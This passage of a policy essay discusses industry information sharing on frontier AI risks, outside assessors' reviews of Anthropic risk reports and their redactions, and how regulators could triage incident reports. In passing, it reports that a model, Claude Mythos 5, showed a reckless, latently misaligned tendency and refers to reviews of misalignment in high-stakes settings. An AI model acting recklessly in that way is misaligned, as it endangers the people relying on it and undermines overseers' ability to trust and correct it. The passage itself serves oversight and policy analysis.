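Developers can also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that members of the forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. They share information about weaknesses in models, such as ways around safeguards; people who try to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for safety and security, for instance to improve their tests or defences.

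The forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples. The agreement also leaves a gap for latent misalignment, because it covers capabilities related to "model autonomy". Claude Mythos 5's recklessness was a tendency rather than a capability, so a company could decide that it did not have to share such a finding. No Chinese developer is among the six, so a warning might not reach the company that needs it, much as United's warning did not reach TWA.

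The forum wants to keep this sharing separate from legally required incident reports. Companies would describe fewer near-misses to competitors if doing so automatically created a duty to report them to a regulator. The forum also wants reporting deadlines that leave time for analysis, since a company that must explain a cause within hours may give the wrong one. Anthropic's revision of its Mythos 5 diagnosis supports that concern.

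The brief is less convincing where it groups near-misses with lower-risk events and recommends voluntary channels for them. A near-miss can be very dangerous even if it causes little harm, and the forum's member companies would benefit from fewer duties. A regulator could keep the voluntary channel for most near-misses but require a confidential report when the worst credible harm is severe.

### Outside assessors and what they may publish

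An assessor with access to a developer's records can catch a report that is accurate but too mild. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research could produce dangerous models before there are safeguards for them. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

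METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

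"Not yet two" and "1.97" are both accurate, but they give readers different impressions. The difference shows how much wording matters near a threshold, where a developer has the most to gain by rounding down, though it does not prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

The terms of access determine how much the public learns from an assessor. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal text to work from, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR saw much more for the study of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes training metrics, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff.

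This time Anthropic used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

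A regulator could require the assessor to send it the full version and let the developer redact only the public one. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the evidence. Either measure would let officials check the grade without publishing commercial secrets. The assessor would also need the power to request tests, because neither measure would reveal a danger that the developer had never tested for.

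### Would serious reports get lost?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad reporting duties could produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones. It adds that requiring reports does not provide the staff to respond to them. Scott and colleagues likewise question whether China's industry ministry can handle every flaw that companies report under the 2021 rules. AI developers could easily file even more reports, because they run huge numbers of automated tests and many produce some odd behaviour.

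Officials would not need to see most of these findings. When Anthropic searched its records for further intrusions, its first scan flagged only about 2% of the records for closer review. A developer could sort its findings in the same way, report the severe ones promptly and summarise the rest every month or quarter. It could also combine repeated findings with the same cause into a single report.

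A forward-looking grade would make this sorting easier by giving developers and officials a common test of which findings are urgent. Under the present method, nearly every hazard scores zero, so a regulator who received a thousand reports would have no official basis for choosing which to read first.

The developer would still grade its own findings first, and it could grade an alarming result as trivial. Outside assessors could check a random sample of the findings the developer graded low. If 2% of those grades were wrong, a sample of 150 would include at least one mistake about 95% of the time. One mistake would give the assessors a reason to examine the rest, though it would not prove dishonesty.
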